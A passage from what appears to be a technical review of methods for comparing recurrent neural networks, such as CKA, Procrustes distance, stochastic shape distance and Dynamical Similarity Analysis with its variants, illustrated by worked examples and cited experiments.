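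The second reason is the activation function. A ReLU unit with input weight w turns an input x into (wx + |wx|)/2, so a group of such units can represent |x| as well as x. A tanh unit without an offset responds to −x with the negative of its response to x, so if the inputs are symmetric around zero, no weighted sum of such units correlates with |x|. This difference exists before training, and training need not remove it. It could explain why ReLU networks group together. It could not explain why an untrained ReLU network resembled the trained tanh network more than the trained ReLU network did, though shared input might.

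### Shuffling the time steps

Geometric scores also take no account of the order in which states follow one another. Let the rows of X and Y be the hidden states of two networks, and let P be a permutation matrix that puts the rows of both into the same new order. Since PᵀP = I,

(PX)ᵀ(PY) = XᵀPᵀPY = XᵀY,

and XᵀX and YᵀY stay the same for the same reason. CCA, CKA and Procrustes distance depend on the data only through these three products, so none of them changes. A researcher could scramble all 3,000 time steps from 100 trials, in the same way for both networks, and get identical scores.

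Matched trials still carry some information about time, because each row pairs states from the same moment. That is why W and −W scored 0 over a full cycle. If the Procrustes match is perfect, Y = XQ, then whenever the first network moves from state a to state b, the second moves from aQ to bQ.

The order of the states matters more when two networks match imperfectly. Suppose their states differ at a tenth of the time steps. A geometric score is the same whether those steps are scattered at random or all come just after the second stimulus, as long as the mismatched states are the same. But only the second pattern would suggest that the networks compare the stimuli differently.

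Even a perfect match does not show what moved the networks from one state to the next.

### Three decision networks with the same average trajectory

A hidden state can move because the recurrent connections push it or because the input does. Galgali, Sahani and Mante (2023) built three models of a perceptual decision with different recurrent dynamics, and tuned the inputs over time so that all three had the same average trajectories. The first model has two stable points, one for each choice, and its state moves away from the middle towards one of them. The second has a line attractor, which holds the accumulated evidence. The third has a single stable point at the origin, so old evidence leaks away.

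Nejatbakhsh, Geadah and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances*, explain why this is easy in a linear system. Let the state follow

x_t = A x_{t−1} + b_t + noise,

where A is the recurrent matrix and b_t is the input. The average state then follows m_t = A m_{t−1} + b_t. For any matrix A, the input b_t = m_t − A m_{t−1} produces whatever average trajectory one wants.

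The table shows this for a single unit that starts at 0 and must have average states of 1, 2 and 3. In the first two rows, noise with variance 1 enters at every step.

| | A = 1.5 (runs away) | A = 1 (holds) | A = 0.5 (leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input at steps 1, 2, 3 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1.5, 2 |
| Variance of the state | 1, 3.25, 8.31 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1.25, 1.31 |
| Noise variance that would match the first column | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2.25, 5.06 | 1, 3, 7.5 |
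| Covariance between steps 1 and 3 with that noise | 2.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

The three systems have identical trial averages, so the Procrustes distance between those averages is zero. Individual trials differ because noise perturbs the state and the recurrent connections then act on the resulting deviation. A deviation of 1 at step 1 grows to 2.25 by step 3 in the first system, stays at 1 in the second and shrinks to 0.25 in the third. The input doesn't affect these deviations because it is the same on every trial.

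Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry*, compared the three kinds of decision network using both Procrustes distance and Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), which fits a linear rule to the way each network's states evolve and compares the fitted rules. They simulated 200 noisy trajectories from 100 networks per class, with randomly drawn parameters. Procrustes distance, applied to the average trajectories, did not clearly separate the classes. With DSA, a linear classifier identified a network's class almost perfectly. (The paper reports 5,000 comparisons in total, which fits 100 networks altogether better than 300, since 300 networks form 44,850 pairs.)

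DSA used the individual noisy trials, while Procrustes distance used only the averages, so this was not a test of the two formulas on the same data. In *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks*, Duong, Zhou and colleagues (2022) criticise existing geometric measures for ignoring the size and shape of the noise, and they extend Procrustes distance to include it. Their stochastic shape distance can compare both the average state and the covariance of the states around it at each time step. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues cite work in which this distance separated systems with identical averages. In the table, the second row would distinguish the systems.

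Nejatbakhsh and colleagues then tuned both the input and the noise of the other two systems to match the averages and covariances of the two-attractor system, as in the third row of the table. Neither Procrustes distance nor stochastic shape distance could now distinguish the three systems. The systems still differed in how a state at one time step relates to states at later ones, which the last row of the table measures. DSA still separated them when the researchers chose its settings well, but could fail otherwise.

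A geometric measure can also detect this difference if it includes covariances between time steps. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues propose one such measure, the causal optimal transport distance. It is roughly the minimum distance that one system's random trajectories must move to become the other's, when the matching of trajectories at each moment cannot depend on the future. It distinguished all three systems and, unlike DSA, responded to the amount of noise in a simple one-unit system. DSA's insensitivity to noise is preferable for comparing update rules, but not for comparing how reliably two networks perform.

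An artificial network usually has no internal noise, so repeating a trial gives exactly the same hidden states. To see how networks trained from different seeds respond to small perturbations, the researcher has to add noise. A false match between these networks is less likely because it depends on a separate input for each network, tuned at every step, whereas networks trained on the same task receive the same inputs, though through different input weights. In delayed discrimination, for instance, the networks receive no pulse during the delay that could hide a difference in their recurrent dynamics. The risk is greater when comparing a network with a brain, because nobody knows exactly what inputs the recorded neurons received.

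### The same attractor in different shapes

Geometric scores can also separate networks that have the same dynamics. Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 networks of 50 units on the 3-bit flip-flop, varying the architecture, activation function, learning rate and seed. All of them stored the eight memories at the corners of a cube. Under Procrustes distance, the networks grouped by architecture and activation function, and a linear classifier could identify both with high accuracy. The DSA distances were close to zero, and the classifier did little better than chance. Ostrow and colleagues cite the 2019 study as evidence that the networks have equivalent dynamics, so their test is subject to that study's limits.

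Their experiment with a ring attractor avoids this problem, because the two systems are equivalent by construction. A ring attractor is a closed loop of stable states, which can store a direction such as the way an animal's head is pointing. In this network, which had between 100 and 250 units, the stored direction corresponds to a bump of activity among neighbouring units. A constant input moved the bump round the ring at a roughly constant speed. Ostrow and colleagues recorded the activity s of each unit and transformed it into

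r = 1 / (1 + exp(−βs)),

with β ranging from 0.1 to 4. When β is 0.1, equal steps in s give nearly equal steps in r: values of 0, 0.5 and 1 become 0.500, 0.512 and 0.525. When β is 4, they become 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, so the second step is only about a quarter as large as the first. The bump becomes narrower and the ring bends out of its plane into further dimensions.

Ostrow and colleagues deformed recorded activity from a ring network with a continuous, invertible transformation, which is a conjugacy. The DSA distance from the ring at β = 0.1 stayed between 0.05 and 0.12 throughout, on a scale that runs to π. Procrustes distance changed, because no rotation can flatten the bent ring. The test is limited because it did not involve training networks with narrower bumps, and two separately trained ring networks could differ in other ways, such as how well they resist noise.

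How much a difference in geometry lowers a similarity score depends on the measure. Suppose one network's states trace the circle (cos θ, sin θ) and another's trace the bent loop (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ), with θ advancing at the same rate in both. Linear CKA is 0.71 and the Procrustes angle is 45°, but both canonical correlations are 1 because CCA can match the circle to the loop's first two coordinates without using the other two. If the loop did not contain the circle, the canonical correlations would be lower too.

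Adding information about time to a geometric score does not necessarily help. Ostrow and colleagues compared a GRU and a vanilla network trained to produce sine waves. They measured the Procrustes distance between the networks' average trajectories, first using each state alone and then combining it with the states just before it. Neither version showed the networks to be highly similar, but DSA did.

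### Large irrelevant activity and small essential activity

The bent loop scores lower because it has activity that the circle lacks. Qian and Pehlevan showed that such activity can push CKA towards 0 even when one network contains an exact copy of the other's solution. They calculated that, with large unrelated noise and many more units than samples, CKA is at most about √(k/P), where k is the number of directions in the shared solution and P is the number of samples. For three directions and 3,000 samples, this bound is about 0.03.

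The usual situation in recurrent networks is the reverse, with many more samples than units. The effect is still strong. Suppose the first network's activity has three directions with variance 1, and the second network of 128 units has the same three and 125 unrelated ones. With plenty of samples, the scores are:

| Variance of each unrelated direction | Linear CKA | First network predicts second | Second predicts first | CCA (mean) | SVCCA (95%) |
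|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.19 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

SVCCA keeps the largest directions that together account for 95% of the variance and discards the rest as noise. Once the unrelated directions are larger than the shared ones, 121 unrelated directions account for that 95%, so SVCCA discards the shared directions, which contain the solution, and its score drops from 1 to 0. CCA avoids this because it ignores the variances.

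The opposite problem arises when the computation depends on a small part of the activity. In motor cortex, activity builds up before a movement along directions that do not drive the muscles, and this preparatory activity helps to determine the movement that follows. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues modelled this with a two-variable system in which an input accumulates along a preparatory axis and the state then rotates a quarter turn onto an output axis. They compared this system with one that contains only a noisy copy of its output. As they scaled the preparatory activity down, Procrustes distance and stochastic shape distance between the systems fell towards zero, although only the first system still contained the plan for the movement in advance. DSA and the causal distance levelled off instead.

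Two systems can have nearly the same geometry but different dynamics. In the first, a unit's state at step 1 is random with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, and its state at step 2 is 150 times as large. In the second, the state is exactly 0 at step 1 and random with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 at step 2. Procrustes distance is 0 because the average states are the same. Stochastic shape distance is 0.01 because the spreads are almost the same at both steps. The causal distance is 1.50 because the early state completely determines the final one in the first system but gives no information about it in the second.

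Networks that solve the same task are unavoidably similar to some degree. If two networks produce the correct output through a linear readout, both must contain that output as a weighted sum of their units' activity. Qian and Pehlevan therefore suggest looking separately at the activity that the readout ignores. In a task that requires a network to remember an angle, they compared ordinary networks with networks trained to differ from them. The states of one kind partly predicted those of the other, but not after the researchers removed the directions used by the readout. A moderate score before that step might have suggested a shared mechanism, even though it reflected only the shared output.

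### One function, many geometries

These examples leave open how much freedom a network's geometry has when its function is fixed. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, answer this exactly for a two-layer linear network without recurrence,

y = W₂W₁x,

where the hidden layer is h = W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged. The hidden states become Qh, so they can stretch and shear freely. Input directions that have nothing to do with the task give further freedom, because the hidden layer can represent them as long as the readout cancels their effect. In one example, Braun and colleagues chose weights that arranged the hidden states of a set of items in the shape of an elephant, while the network still performed its task perfectly.

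The converse also holds. Two networks can have identical hidden states and different outputs, because the difference can lie entirely in W₂.

The geometry is fixed, apart from rotations and reflections, if the network also minimises certain quantities. Braun and colleagues describe one solution that minimises the total squared size of the weights, and another that minimises the total squared size of the hidden activity and the readout weights. These solutions can have different geometries even when they compute the same function.

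Braun and colleagues let networks drift at random among weights that solve their task, then measured how well the hidden states of one network linearly predicted those of another. Predictions were slightly better, on average, when the two networks computed the same function than when they computed different ones. But accuracy depended mainly on the kind of solution. Networks that also represented irrelevant inputs predicted others well, while networks with minimal solutions predicted them poorly.

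Braun and colleagues tested three pressures that might explain why networks so often develop similar geometries. Of the three, only resistance to noise in the weights restricts the geometry. Performance on new data depends only on the overall function, and the extra error from noise in the inputs depends on the product W₂W₁, not on the separate values of W₁ and W₂. In contrast, noise in W₂ causes more error when the hidden activity is large, and noise in W₁ causes more error when W₂ is large. With one unit per layer, an input of 1 and a required output of 1, the added error is proportional to w₁² + w₂². Weights of 1 and 1 give 2, while weights of 10 and 0.1 give about 100, although both networks compute the same function.

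Simulations with nonlinear networks gave similar results. Braun and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 ReLU units to recognise handwritten digits. They could reshape the hidden activity for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted label of any training image. When they expanded networks with unnecessary or rescaled units, accuracy stayed the same but generally fell faster when they added noise to the weights.

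None of these networks was recurrent, so the results carry over only in part. The hidden states of a linear recurrent network can be stretched in the same way, as long as the recurrent matrix changes from W_h to QW_hQ⁻¹. The two versions are then conjugate, and any score that counts stretching as a difference understates how similar they are. Most such stretches are not possible in a tanh network, but two of the constructions that Braun and colleagues used still change its geometry without changing its outputs. One adds a unit with no outgoing connections, and the other duplicates a unit and halves the outgoing weights of both copies.

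The result about noise in the weights is less certain to carry over to recurrent networks. An error in a recurrent weight acts again at every time step, so its effect depends on the dynamics as well as on the size of the weights and activity. Qian and Pehlevan trained their 40 integration networks with a small penalty on large weights, and the networks' states predicted one another almost perfectly. This fits the idea that a preference for small weights leads to a shared geometry, but they did not vary the penalty to test it.

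### What geometric scores are good for

Geometric scores can be a good way to compare what information a simple readout can extract from networks' activity, which is a separate question from how the networks compute. Suppose one network's states X perfectly predict another's states Y, so that Y = XM for some matrix M. Any weighted sum of the second network's units, Yw, then equals X(Mw), which is a weighted sum of the first network's units. A linear readout can therefore extract from the first network anything it can extract from the second, even if the two networks arrive at their states through different dynamics. This is relevant to studying what a downstream brain area could learn from a population of neurons.

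The guarantee weakens when the score is below 1. A variable that accounts for 1% of the variance could be missing entirely while linear predictivity is 0.99, so a researcher who cares about a particular variable should try to decode it directly. Qian and Pehlevan did this for context-dependent integration. In ordinary networks, a linear decoder could identify the relevant stream from the activity. In a network whose states predicted those of the ordinary networks poorly, the linear decoder did worse and a nonlinear one was needed to reach similar accuracy, so the low geometric score reflected a real difference in how accessible the information was.

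Geometric scores are not always much worse than dynamical ones at identifying dynamics. In *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs*, Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024) took trajectories from the Lorenz attractor, a standard chaotic system, and added different noise to two copies of each. They then repeatedly halved the noise and measured how much each dissimilarity score changed, since an ideal score would depend only on the shared attractor. The change was 0.017 for DSA, 0.039 for Procrustes and 0.045 for CKA, and Guilhot and colleagues call DSA's advantage very slight. DSA's score was also the furthest from zero, although the underlying trajectories were identical.

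The gap was wider in trained recurrent networks. Guilhot and colleagues trained some networks on parts of a compound task, froze most of their weights, and then trained them on the whole task. Earlier work suggested that the more parts a network had been trained on, the more its dynamics should resemble those of a network trained freely on the whole task, but only DSA showed this order.

Ostrow and colleagues recommend using DSA together with shape analyses to judge how well a model fits data. An experiment by Nejatbakhsh and colleagues on two image-generating models supports using more than one measure. These models turn random noise into a picture over many steps, guided by a text prompt such as "bird" or "car". Stochastic shape distance and the causal distance were smaller between sets of runs with the same prompt than between sets with different prompts. Neither DSA nor Procrustes distance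 showed this pattern. The reason is fairly clear for Procrustes distance, since the average trajectories for different prompts decoded into pictures that looked almost the same.

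## Comparing how states evolve: Dynamical Similarity Analysis

Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA) compares the rules by which two networks' states evolve, using only recordings of those states. Ostrow and colleagues designed it partly for brains, where an experimenter usually cannot search for fixed points or push activity to a chosen state.

### From recordings to a matrix

The calculation has five steps:

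1. Record each network's hidden states over many trials, at equal time intervals.
2. Join each state to the states just before it in the same trial, so that one long row holds a short stretch of history. The rows form a matrix H.
3. Apply a singular value decomposition to H, keep the r largest components, and rescale them to equal variance.
4. Find the r × r matrix A that best predicts the components at the next step from the current ones: v_{t+1} ≈ A v_t.
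5. Compare the two networks' matrices:

d(A_x, A_y) = min over C of ‖A_x − C A_y C⁻¹‖,

where C ranges over all rotations and reflections. There is also an angular version, the arccos of the normalised overlap between A_x and C A_y C⁻¹, which runs from 0 to π.

For the flip-flop networks, Ostrow and colleagues first reduced the 50 units to 10 principal components. They then joined 75 time steps to get 750 numbers per row, and kept 100 components, so that a 100 × 100 matrix represented each network's dynamics.

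DSA fits each network separately, so the rows of the two data sets need not correspond, whereas the geometric measures need matched trials. Unlike those measures, DSA depends on the order of the time steps, so shuffling the steps within a trial would ruin the fit.

### Why a linear model can describe a nonlinear network

A recurrent network's update rule F is nonlinear, so a single matrix looks too simple to describe it. The justification comes from the Koopman operator, which acts on measurements of the state instead of on the state itself. If g is any function that assigns a number to each hidden state, the operator K turns g into its value one step later:

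(Kg)(h) = g(F(h)).

K is linear even when F is nonlinear, because the next value of a sum of two measurements is the sum of their next values. But there are infinitely many possible measurements, so a finite matrix can usually only approximate K.

Sometimes a few measurements are enough. Take a system of two variables,

u_{t+1} = 0.9u_t and v_{t+1} = 0.5v_t + u_t².

The squared term makes the system nonlinear. But if we track w = u² as a third variable, then w_{t+1} = 0.81w_t and v_{t+1} = 0.5v_t + w_t, so a 3 × 3 matrix describes the system exactly.

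Researchers rarely know which functions to add, so DSA uses earlier states instead. In this example, v_t − 0.5v_{t−1} equals the previous value of u². The history of v therefore already contains the missing square, and

v_{t+1} = 1.31v_t − 0.405v_{t−1}

holds exactly, without any measurement of u.

Delays also compensate for unrecorded units. Suppose a researcher records only the first unit of the two-unit network W, which rotates its state by 45 degrees per step. The unit's activity is 0.71 at both step 1 and step 7, but it is 0 at step 2 and 1 at step 8, so the current value alone does not determine the next one. With one delay, the rule x_{t+1} = 1.41x_t − x_{t−1} predicts the next value perfectly. (For −W, the first coefficient is −1.41.) Takens proved in 1981 that enough delays generally recover the full state of a partly observed system, up to a smooth change of coordinates.

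Networks with several memories are harder to describe with a linear model. The one-unit network h_t = tanh(2h_{t−1}) has three fixed points, whereas a linear rule h_t = ah_{t−1} has only one, unless a = 1, in which case every state is a fixed point. The sign of h does evolve linearly, because it never changes, and it shows where the state will settle. Including delayed states in each row of data approximates this sign. If the oldest state in a row is h, the later ones are tanh(2h), tanh(2tanh(2h)) and so on, which approach 0.96 if h is positive and −0.96 if h is negative.

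### Why C appears on both sides

Suppose two networks follow the same linear rule in different coordinates, with y = Cx. Then

y_{t+1} = Cx_{t+1} = CAx_t = CAC⁻¹y_t.

In CAC⁻¹, C⁻¹ converts the second network's state into the first network's coordinates, A advances it one step, and C converts the result back. This is the conjugacy equation for linear maps.

Multiplying A by C only on the left would rotate the state that follows each state, but not the state it started from. For example, if A keeps the first of two variables and halves the second, it has a line attractor. If C is a 90-degree rotation, CAC⁻¹ keeps the second variable and halves the first, so there is still a line attractor, rotated by 90 degrees. But CA makes every state spiral into the origin.

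Any invertible linear C would preserve the dynamics, but restricting C to rotations and reflections makes d a proper distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. Despite this restriction, the rescaling in step 3 can let DSA ignore linear stretching, as CCA does. If one network's states are an invertible linear transformation of the other's, and r is large enough to keep all the active directions, the rescaled components differ only by a rotation or reflection. As with SVCCA, this fails if the cutoff keeps different directions in the two networks.

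### W and −W again

For W and −W, we can skip the fitting and compare the matrices directly. W rotates the state by 45 degrees per step, and −W rotates it by 225. If C is a rotation, it leaves −W unchanged, because the order of two rotations in a plane makes no difference. The distance is then ‖2W‖, or 2.83. If C is a reflection, it reverses the direction of turning, so −W becomes a rotation by −225 degrees, which is the same as 135. The distance between rotations by 45 and 135 degrees is 2, which is the minimum.

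The eigenvalues give the same answer. For rotations, and for other matrices with perpendicular eigenvectors, the DSA distance is the smallest mismatch that can be achieved by pairing the eigenvalues of one matrix with those of the other. The eigenvalues of W lie on the unit circle at 45 and −45 degrees, and the eigenvalues of −W lie at 135 and −135 degrees. Each is √2 away from its partner, so the distance is √(2 + 2) = 2. The angular distance is π/2.

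Two mistakes would reduce the distance to 0. The first is multiplying by C on the left only, because C = −I would then turn −W into W. The second is recording only every second step, because the fit would then give W² for both networks, since (−W)² = W².

### Tests of what DSA responds to

The 240 flip-flop networks covered four architectures, two activation functions and two learning rates, with an average of 15 networks per combination. Ostrow and colleagues kept only networks with a mean squared error below 0.05 and ran them all on the same 64 input sequences. DSA did not separate the networks by architecture, whereas Procrustes distance did.

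This fits the 2019 fixed-point results, but it does not measure how much networks differ from seed to seed, because the analysis grouped networks by architecture and activation function. The small distances could also have other causes, such as the shared input. The same pulses kept moving the states in every network, and DSA fitted a single rule to those states.

The number of components also affects the angular distance. Suppose W and −W each had 98 extra directions that hold their values perfectly. The plain distance would still be 2, but the angular distance would fall from 90 degrees to 11. Training on memory tasks favors such directions, and a large number of them can hide a real difference in a few others.

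Ostrow and colleagues also tested whether DSA responds when the topology changes, since a measure that always gave small distances would be useless. They took the ring attractor, whose activity they had earlier bent without affecting the DSA distance, and cut the ring by removing neighbouring units. If each unit connects to others up to l positions away, removing l units breaks the loop completely and leaves a curved line of stable states. The parameter α = 1 − c/l, where c is the number of units removed, is 1 for an intact ring and 0 for a complete cut. The networks had 200 to 300 units after the cut. An input of constant size pushed the bump of activity back and forth at random to keep it from getting stuck at one end of the line.

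The DSA distance from the fully cut network stayed near 0 for most values of α, then jumped almost to π/2 at about 0.9, slightly before the ring was complete. Ostrow and colleagues had expected the early jump because the data were noisy, and noise can presumably carry the bump across a small gap. In *Fast dynamical similarity analysis*, Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues (2025) repeated the test and found the rise at about 0.7. DSA therefore detects a change in how the bump moves, which need not coincide exactly with the change in topology.

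DSA had found the GRU and the vanilla network that produce sine waves highly similar, but it no longer did when Ostrow and colleagues removed the delays. Comparing the networks' power spectra, which show how strongly each frequency is present, also missed the similarity, giving an angular distance of 1.41. Both results come from a single pair of networks. The delays may have been needed because each network produced waves of many frequencies, so the same matrix had to describe loops travelled at different speeds, and recent history reveals the speed more directly than position does.

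DSA can also compare how networks learn, by treating a network's activity after each round of training as its state. Ostrow and colleagues trained 50 small feedforward networks with each of four learning rules, from different random starts. The networks followed different paths, but a linear classifier could still identify the rule from the DSA distances with 89% accuracy when two closely related rules were counted as one.

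### Networks that learn a task in parts

Guilhot and colleagues tested whether DSA can follow dynamics as they develop. They used tasks that combine simpler ones, such as remembering a choice through a delay and choosing the weaker of two stimuli. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo had earlier found that networks solve such a task by combining the dynamics they use for its parts.

Guilhot and colleagues trained 72 networks under each training schedule and compared only networks with the same hyperparameters. DSA alone ranked the schedules in the expected order, as the previous section described. The team also compared networks at six stages of training, which gave 3,456 pairs. Pairs with a larger gap in accuracy tended to have a larger DSA distance, a pattern that neither CKA nor Procrustes showed. The relationship was clear but weak, accounting for 12% of the variance, and networks with equal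 accuracy could have different dynamics.

DSA was also a fairly coarse measure of shared training. It distinguished between networks that shared all, some or none of their training tasks, but not between different degrees of partial overlap.

The results differed for Mamba, a more recent architecture that also carries a hidden state from step to step. Most of the trained Mamba networks had dynamics much like those of untrained ones. Guilhot and colleagues, who describe these results as exploratory, suggest that Mamba learns simple tasks mainly in the layers that read the hidden state. If so, a small DSA distance between two Mamba seeds might reflect their shared architecture more than a shared learned solution.

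### Settings that change the score

Published analyses use very different settings:

| Experiment | Time steps joined | Components kept (r) | Reduction beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-bit flip-flop | 75 | 100 | 10 principal components |
| Three decision networks | 100 | 50 | none reported |
| Deformed ring | 10 | 1,000 | none reported |
| Ring to line | 10 | 100 | none reported |
| Visual memory tasks (2026, below) | 2 | 3 | 10 principal components |

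With too few delays, the model lacks the information to predict the next state. With too many, it has little data to fit, because a trial of T steps joined p at a time gives only T − p transitions. A rank that is too low omits part of the dynamics, and one that is too high adds components that mostly fit noise. Ostrow and colleagues suggest choosing the number of delays and the rank by how well the model predicts the next step. They found that prediction quality did not depend much on the exact choice, but the distances may be less stable. In the experiment on learning rules, the classifier's accuracy fell from 89% to an average of 80% over a range of settings.

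Reducing the data to a few principal components before running DSA saves time and often improves the fit. It also discards low-variance activity, even if the computation depends on that activity. In motor cortex, for example, the computation can depend on small preparatory activity.

Noise can help or harm DSA, depending on its source. Noise inside a network pushes the state off its usual path, which shows how deviations grow or shrink. Without it, DSA would give a distance of 0 for two networks that travel round the same circle, even if only one of them returned to the circle after being pushed off it. Measurement noise makes past measurements less predictive of future ones. If its variance is a quarter of the signal's, a direct fit makes a perfect memory look as if it lost 20% of its content at every step.

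The result also depends on the choice of distance. If one network's deviations all shrink by 10% per step and another's by 50%, the angular distance between their raw matrices is 0, because one matrix is a multiple of the other. The plain distance is 0.57 for two units and grows with the number of units.

A DSA distance of 0.2 has no fixed meaning. Distances are comparable only when researchers use the same delays, rank, sampling interval, initial dimensionality reduction and form of distance for every network. Even then, they need a reference value to interpret a distance.

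Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels over Symbols*, used the distance between seeds as that reference. They trained LSTM networks on 43 visual memory tasks. Some networks received images, processed by a pretrained vision model, and others received symbolic descriptions of the same images. Bai and colleagues then froze the recurrent weights of the symbol-trained networks and retrained only the input and output connections on images. They asked whether these hybrids had the same dynamics as networks trained on images from the start.

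The comparison used six seeds of each kind and averaged the distances over 12 tasks. At the default settings, the hybrids were about as close to the image-trained networks as those networks were to one another. Networks with untrained recurrent weights were much further away. After the first layer, the hybrids' inputs still differed from those of the image-trained networks, so the match in dynamics did not simply come from matching inputs.

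Bai and colleagues then varied the settings. Changing the optimiser or its random seed moved the average distances by at most 0.012, but the choice of model mattered more. The hybrids stayed within the seed-to-seed range in 8 of 11 configurations but exceeded it with two principal components, three delays or a rank of 2. Staying within the range meant that a statistical test over 12 tasks found no significant excess, which Bai and colleagues note is not evidence of equivalence. The trials were six frames long, so the default model describes each network's dynamics on a task with only nine numbers.

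### Separating a network from its input

DSA fits a single rule to all changes in the state, including those caused by the input. Suppose a unit follows x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + u_t, where the input u is constant within a trial and differs between trials. The unit soon settles at 2u. Fitting x_{t+1} = Ax_t to these settled states gives A = 1, which implies perfect memory, although without the input the unit would lose half its activity at each step.

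Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, address this by fitting

x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t,

where A describes the network's own dynamics and B describes how the input enters. A change of coordinates C turns A into CAC⁻¹ and B into CB. An input's effect on the state k steps later is A^k B, which becomes CA^k B because the inner copies of C and C⁻¹ cancel. InputDSA places these effects side by side in a matrix K = (B, AB, A²B, …) for each network and finds the C that minimises ‖CK_x − K_y‖. Since C now appears on one side only, this is an ordinary Procrustes problem with an exact solution, which takes about a millisecond to compute. The same C then gives separate scores for the mismatch in A and the mismatch in B.

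Huang, Ostrow and colleagues tested the method on simulated systems that combined one of two sets of internal dynamics with one of two input matrices. They recorded two of each system's 20 variables. The table shows silhouette scores from one example. These scores measure how clearly the distances separate the true groups, and the best possible score is 1.

| Method | Grouping by internal dynamics | Grouping by input effects |
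|---|---|---|
| DSA | 0.60 | not available |
| Ordinary regression with inputs | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| InputDSA | 0.94 | 0.83 |

InputDSA also gave the clearest separation over 100 repetitions. Ordinary regression estimates input effects poorly because the input also reaches the 18 unrecorded variables, which later influence the recorded ones. The regression wrongly treats these delayed effects as part of B. InputDSA avoids this with a technique from control engineering that first estimates the unrecorded variables from past states and inputs. Researchers who record every unit of an artificial network need this technique less, although keeping only the leading principal components brings back some of the problem.

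The separate scores can show where trained networks differ. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues independently trained 15 recurrent networks to steer a simulated fly to the source of an odour. The five best succeeded in 20% to 65% of attempts, and the five worst never succeeded. The successful networks responded to their inputs in similar ways, and these responses differed clearly from those of the unsuccessful networks. Internal dynamics did not differ significantly between the two groups. With only five networks in each group, these results are suggestive at most.

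InputDSA needs an input that varies enough to determine A and B. In the example of the settled unit, A = 1 with B = 0 and A = 0.5 with B = 1 fit the data equally well, so no method could determine from the data which is correct. In addition, inputs in the model only add to the state. In GRU and LSTM networks, they also control gates that multiply the state, so the model captures their effect only approximately.

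### Faster comparisons and what they measure

Ostrow and colleagues report that one DSA comparison took between 30 seconds and a few minutes on a graphics processor. At 30 seconds each, comparing all 28,680 pairs of their 240 networks would take about ten days on a single processor. Behrad and colleagues developed fastDSA to make such comparisons practical.

The main change is in the search for C. The original method forces C to be an exact rotation or reflection after every adjustment, which is slow. The version that Behrad and colleagues recommend, based on the "Landing" algorithm, lets C drift slightly and keeps pulling it back. In the ring experiments, fastDSA gave much the same distances as DSA and was about 15 times as fast. (The paper's discussion puts the gain at 150 times or more for the deformed ring, which does not match its results section.)

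Behrad and colleagues also tested the search on pairs of matrices that were identical up to a rotation or reflection, so the true distance was 0. The Landing version found a distance near 0 much more often than the original DSA. Because a search can stop at a poor alignment, a DSA distance is an upper limit on the true minimum. Some apparent differences between networks may therefore arise because the search failed to find the best alignment.

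One of the other fast versions allows only rotations. For W and −W it would give 2.83 instead of 2. The restriction doesn't change the result when the rank is odd, because C and −C have the same effect on a matrix and one of them is always a rotation.

The second change in fastDSA is that it chooses the rank automatically. It keeps the singular values above a threshold based on their median, which separates signal from random noise. The method estimates a rank for each of the two networks and uses the larger one, so different pairs in a population may end up with different ranks, even though the settings need to stay fixed across comparisons. In one of the ring experiments, the chosen rank was 156 with the least noise and 29 with the most. Behrad and colleagues add that the method can overestimate the rank when there is very little noise, as is usual in artificial networks. For a population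 of seeds, it would be safer to estimate all the ranks first and then use a single value throughout.

Behrad and colleagues also compared fastDSA with a quicker method that uses only the eigenvalues of the fitted matrices. They tested both methods on two nonlinear systems built to have the same eigenvalues but different eigenvectors. FastDSA separated the systems, but the eigenvalue method had difficulty doing so, which Behrad and colleagues count as an advantage of fastDSA.

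Whether it is an advantage depends on what should count as the same dynamics. Suppose one linear system multiplies its two variables by 0.5 and 0.9 at each step, and another does the same but also adds the second variable to the first. The two systems have the same eigenvalues, but from the state (0, 1), the first moves to (0, 0.9) and the second to (1, 0.9), so the second system's state grows before it decays. The DSA distance between the two matrices is 0.85, even though the systems are conjugate, meaning that an invertible linear map turns one into the other.

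The DSA software's documentation on PyPI, *Generalized DSA*, recommends comparing eigenvalues if only conjugacy matters, because the usual distance also reflects such temporary growth. Ostrow and colleagues nevertheless describe DSA as measuring how far two systems are from being conjugate. Godara and colleagues propose a comparison based on conjugacy itself.

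## Testing whether one network's dynamics map onto another's

Godara and colleagues argue that a DSA distance of 0 doesn't prove that two networks are conjugate, and that a large distance doesn't rule it out, because the rotation or reflection that aligns DSA's two fitted matrices need not correspond to any relabelling of states.

### Conjugate systems that look different

Take the two-unit network W, which rotates its state by 45 degrees per step, and stretch the second axis of its state space by a factor of 3. If S is the matrix with 1 and 3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the stretched network follows the rule

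S W S⁻¹, with rows (0.71, −0.24) and (2.12, 0.71).

The two networks are conjugate, with S as the relabelling. One moves round a circle and the other round an ellipse, and both take eight steps per lap. Yet no rotation or reflection turns one matrix into the other, and the smallest distance between them after any rotation or reflection is about 1.49. If S stretched by a factor of 4 instead, that distance would be 2.19. This is more than the distance of 2 between W and −W, which are not conjugate.

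DSA's rescaling step can avoid this error. Over a full lap, rescaling turns the ellipse back into a circle, so both fits give a 45-degree rotation and the distance is 0.

Rescaling cannot undo a nonlinear distortion. Suppose a system halves x at each step, and its relabelled twin has the state y = x + x³. The relabelling is continuous and invertible. But x³ shrinks to an eighth at each step, so y is the sum of a part that halves and a part that shrinks to an eighth. The history of y follows

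y_{t+1} = 0.625y_t − 0.0625y_{t−1},

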